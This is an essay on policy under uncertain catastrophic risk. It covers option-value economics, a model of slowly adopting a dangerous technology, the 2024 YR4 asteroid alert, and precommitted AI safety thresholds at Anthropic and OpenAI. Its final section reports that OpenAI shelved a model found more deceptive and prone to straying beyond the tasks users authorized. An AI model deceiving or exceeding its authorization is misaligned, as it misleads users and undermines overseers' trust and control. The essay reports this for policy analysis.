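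Here v is the value people get from consumption, and each prime denotes a derivative. The left side measures prudence, or how strongly people save against an uncertain future. The right side is twice their aversion to risk. With economists' standard formulas for v, including those in Jones's growth model, the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Jones's examples used γ values of 1, 2 and 3, and published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

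In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of informative research cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't remove pollution they have released. With γ at 2, the same prospect raises today's consumption if people can remove the pollution, and its overall effect is ambiguous if they can't. They also cite work by Charles Kolstad in which early precaution is a mistake because society can't quickly scale back its pollution controls.

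In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that these other effects leave only a weak economic basis for the advice to keep more options open under uncertainty. Unsettled science is therefore not, by itself, a reason either to act or to delay. The model does not fit extinction well, though, because there would be no second period in which to use the research findings.

There is little evidence on how much the option to wait is worth in practice. One study that the OECD describes found that uncertainty justified protecting more Costa Rican forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In another, 158 people considered paying for cleaner water in an Iowa lake. They implicitly wanted compensation for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more, and it came to over 75% of what they would pay for the cleaner water.

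### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the theory to technologies such as AI. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. The disaster does more harm if the technology has become more powerful by the time it happens.

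Their example starts with a 20% chance that the flaw exists. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they include lesser harms. A flaw takes 20 years on average to show itself, so each quiet year is mild evidence of safety. The 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the industries can't switch back, and the yearly harm in each is one to five times what it produces. Their formula gives these dates for adoption:

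| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The safest industries adopt | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Half have adopted | After 35 years | After 48 years |
| All have adopted | After 43 years | After 59 years |

The faster technology soon becomes much better than the old one, so the safest industries should adopt it earlier. But the riskiest should wait about 16 years longer, because a disaster would do more damage. A short delay also loses a smaller share of the faster technology's value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. This is a direct reply to people who say AI's benefits are too great to postpone.

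The reply works only if the possible harm is large. If the technology would remain worth using even after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also omits deaths that occur during the wait, which are the basis of Bostrom's case for a short delay.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would favor trials in a few industries. But AI changes more than the technology in their model does, and people might learn little about a much stronger system from ten years of using weak ones without a disaster.

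In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Gollier and Treich (2003) similarly argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

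Space agencies have already agreed on how to respond to a small probability of disaster while they wait for better evidence. They plan joint responses to asteroids through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the rules.

| Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact | Response |
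|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | Warn governments and the public |
| Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Up to 50 years | Start planning possible space missions |
| Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Up to 20 years | Start preparing on the ground |

The agencies chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Preparations on the ground start at 10% because astronomers can then say more precisely where the asteroid might fall.

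A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes how three centers independently calculated the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Their first results were around 0.05% and differed by less than a fifth. A month later, all three put the chance above 1%. NASA informed other American agencies, including the one that handles emergencies.

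On 29 January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group of a possible asteroid impact, its first such warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gives a 1.3% chance of impact, with blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site. It adds that the chance could rise to a couple of tens of percent by April, but would more likely fall below 1%.

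SMPAG met two days later and decided it was too early to act. On 5 February, with the chance at 1.6%, its members began to discuss options but thought it too soon to recommend any missions. They planned to reassess by early May. Astronomers kept observing, and eventually published over 500 observations from at least 63 observatories and instruments.

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Five days later it was 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert. In March 2026 astronomers also ruled out an impact with the Moon, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

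The rise before the fall wasn't a mistake. Suppose an asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely places, and the Earth will be in one of them. The chance of impact is 1%. If new observations rule out 68 of the other places, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If the next observations rule out the Earth's place, the chance drops to zero.

Waiting was sensible because the possible impact was nearly eight years away and more observations were certain to help. But the asteroid would have become too faint to see after about April 2025. If astronomers hadn't determined by then whether it would hit, they would have had to wait until June 2028 to observe it again, leaving about four and a half years to prepare.

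The asteroid prompted action even though it threatened a city-sized area at most, so it is a poor precedent for anyone who says that 1% is too small to act on. That action consisted of warnings, meetings and telescope time, so the case also offers little support for drastic action. Unlike with the asteroid, there is no date by which better measurements will settle the risk from AI.

### Policies that help at any level of risk

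Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act without settling the probability, by choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their essay gives no examples, but better security for hospitals and power companies would qualify, because it would protect them from human hackers even if no AI ever escaped control. Testing wastewater for new pathogens would also qualify, because it would help against natural pandemics as well as engineered ones.

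A reader of the essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. They could be helpful and still be far too weak. Suppose a modest programme costs $10 billion, brings $15 billion in ordinary benefits and removes a twentieth of the risk of extinction. A strict one costs $5 trillion, brings no ordinary benefits and removes half of the risk. Counting only the lives of 330 million Americans, at $10 million each, the net results are:

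| Risk of extinction | Modest programme | Strict programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Gain of $7 billion | Loss of $5 trillion |
| 1% | Gain of $1.7 trillion | Gain of $11.5 trillion |

Only the modest programme passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. If the true risk is 1%, a government that adopts only that programme gives up almost $10 trillion of benefit. The strict programme is better at any risk above about 1 in 300.

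If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the risk, the strict programme fails however likely catastrophe is. Their test is a good way to choose what to do first, and hardly anyone who accepts that there is a risk has grounds to refuse a policy that passes it, but the test can't show that a government should do nothing more.

### Agreeing in advance on when to act

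Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond better to new evidence, and they think people can usefully forecast AI milestones even if they can't forecast extinction. Governments and companies could therefore decide now what they will do if a particular sign appears. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak today could accept such a commitment, and would then find it harder to invent a new objection later.

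Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

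METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published its own findings on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

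Anthropic's early warning sign may have appeared months before the company announced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily check who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company reasoned that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger if speed is the problem. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. By contrast, the astronomers tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 shared their measurements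 publicly, and three centers could check one another's calculations.

Meeting the threshold led to a public disclosure, but evidently not to a halt. Two weeks later, Anthropic told Mills only that it may slow down or hold back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On that reading, the warning sign is also a business goal. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

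Faster research also leaves less time to respond. Suppose a dangerous system is three years away at the old pace, and its safeguards take two years to develop. If the pace of AI progress doubles and safety work doesn't speed up, the system arrives in 18 months, six months before the safeguards. Waiting for a doubling before acting would then be too late, although AI might speed up the safety work too.

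OpenAI gave up more in response to a warning sign. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

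This is better evidence that companies will act on a bad result, perhaps because the tests bore directly on a decision OpenAI had to make anyway. But OpenAI gave up only one release. It kept developing stronger models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also set the standard and judged the result itself. A government that preferred to wait before restricting AI could ask for a published test, an outside evaluator to run it, and a law specifying which training or releases must stop if a model fails.
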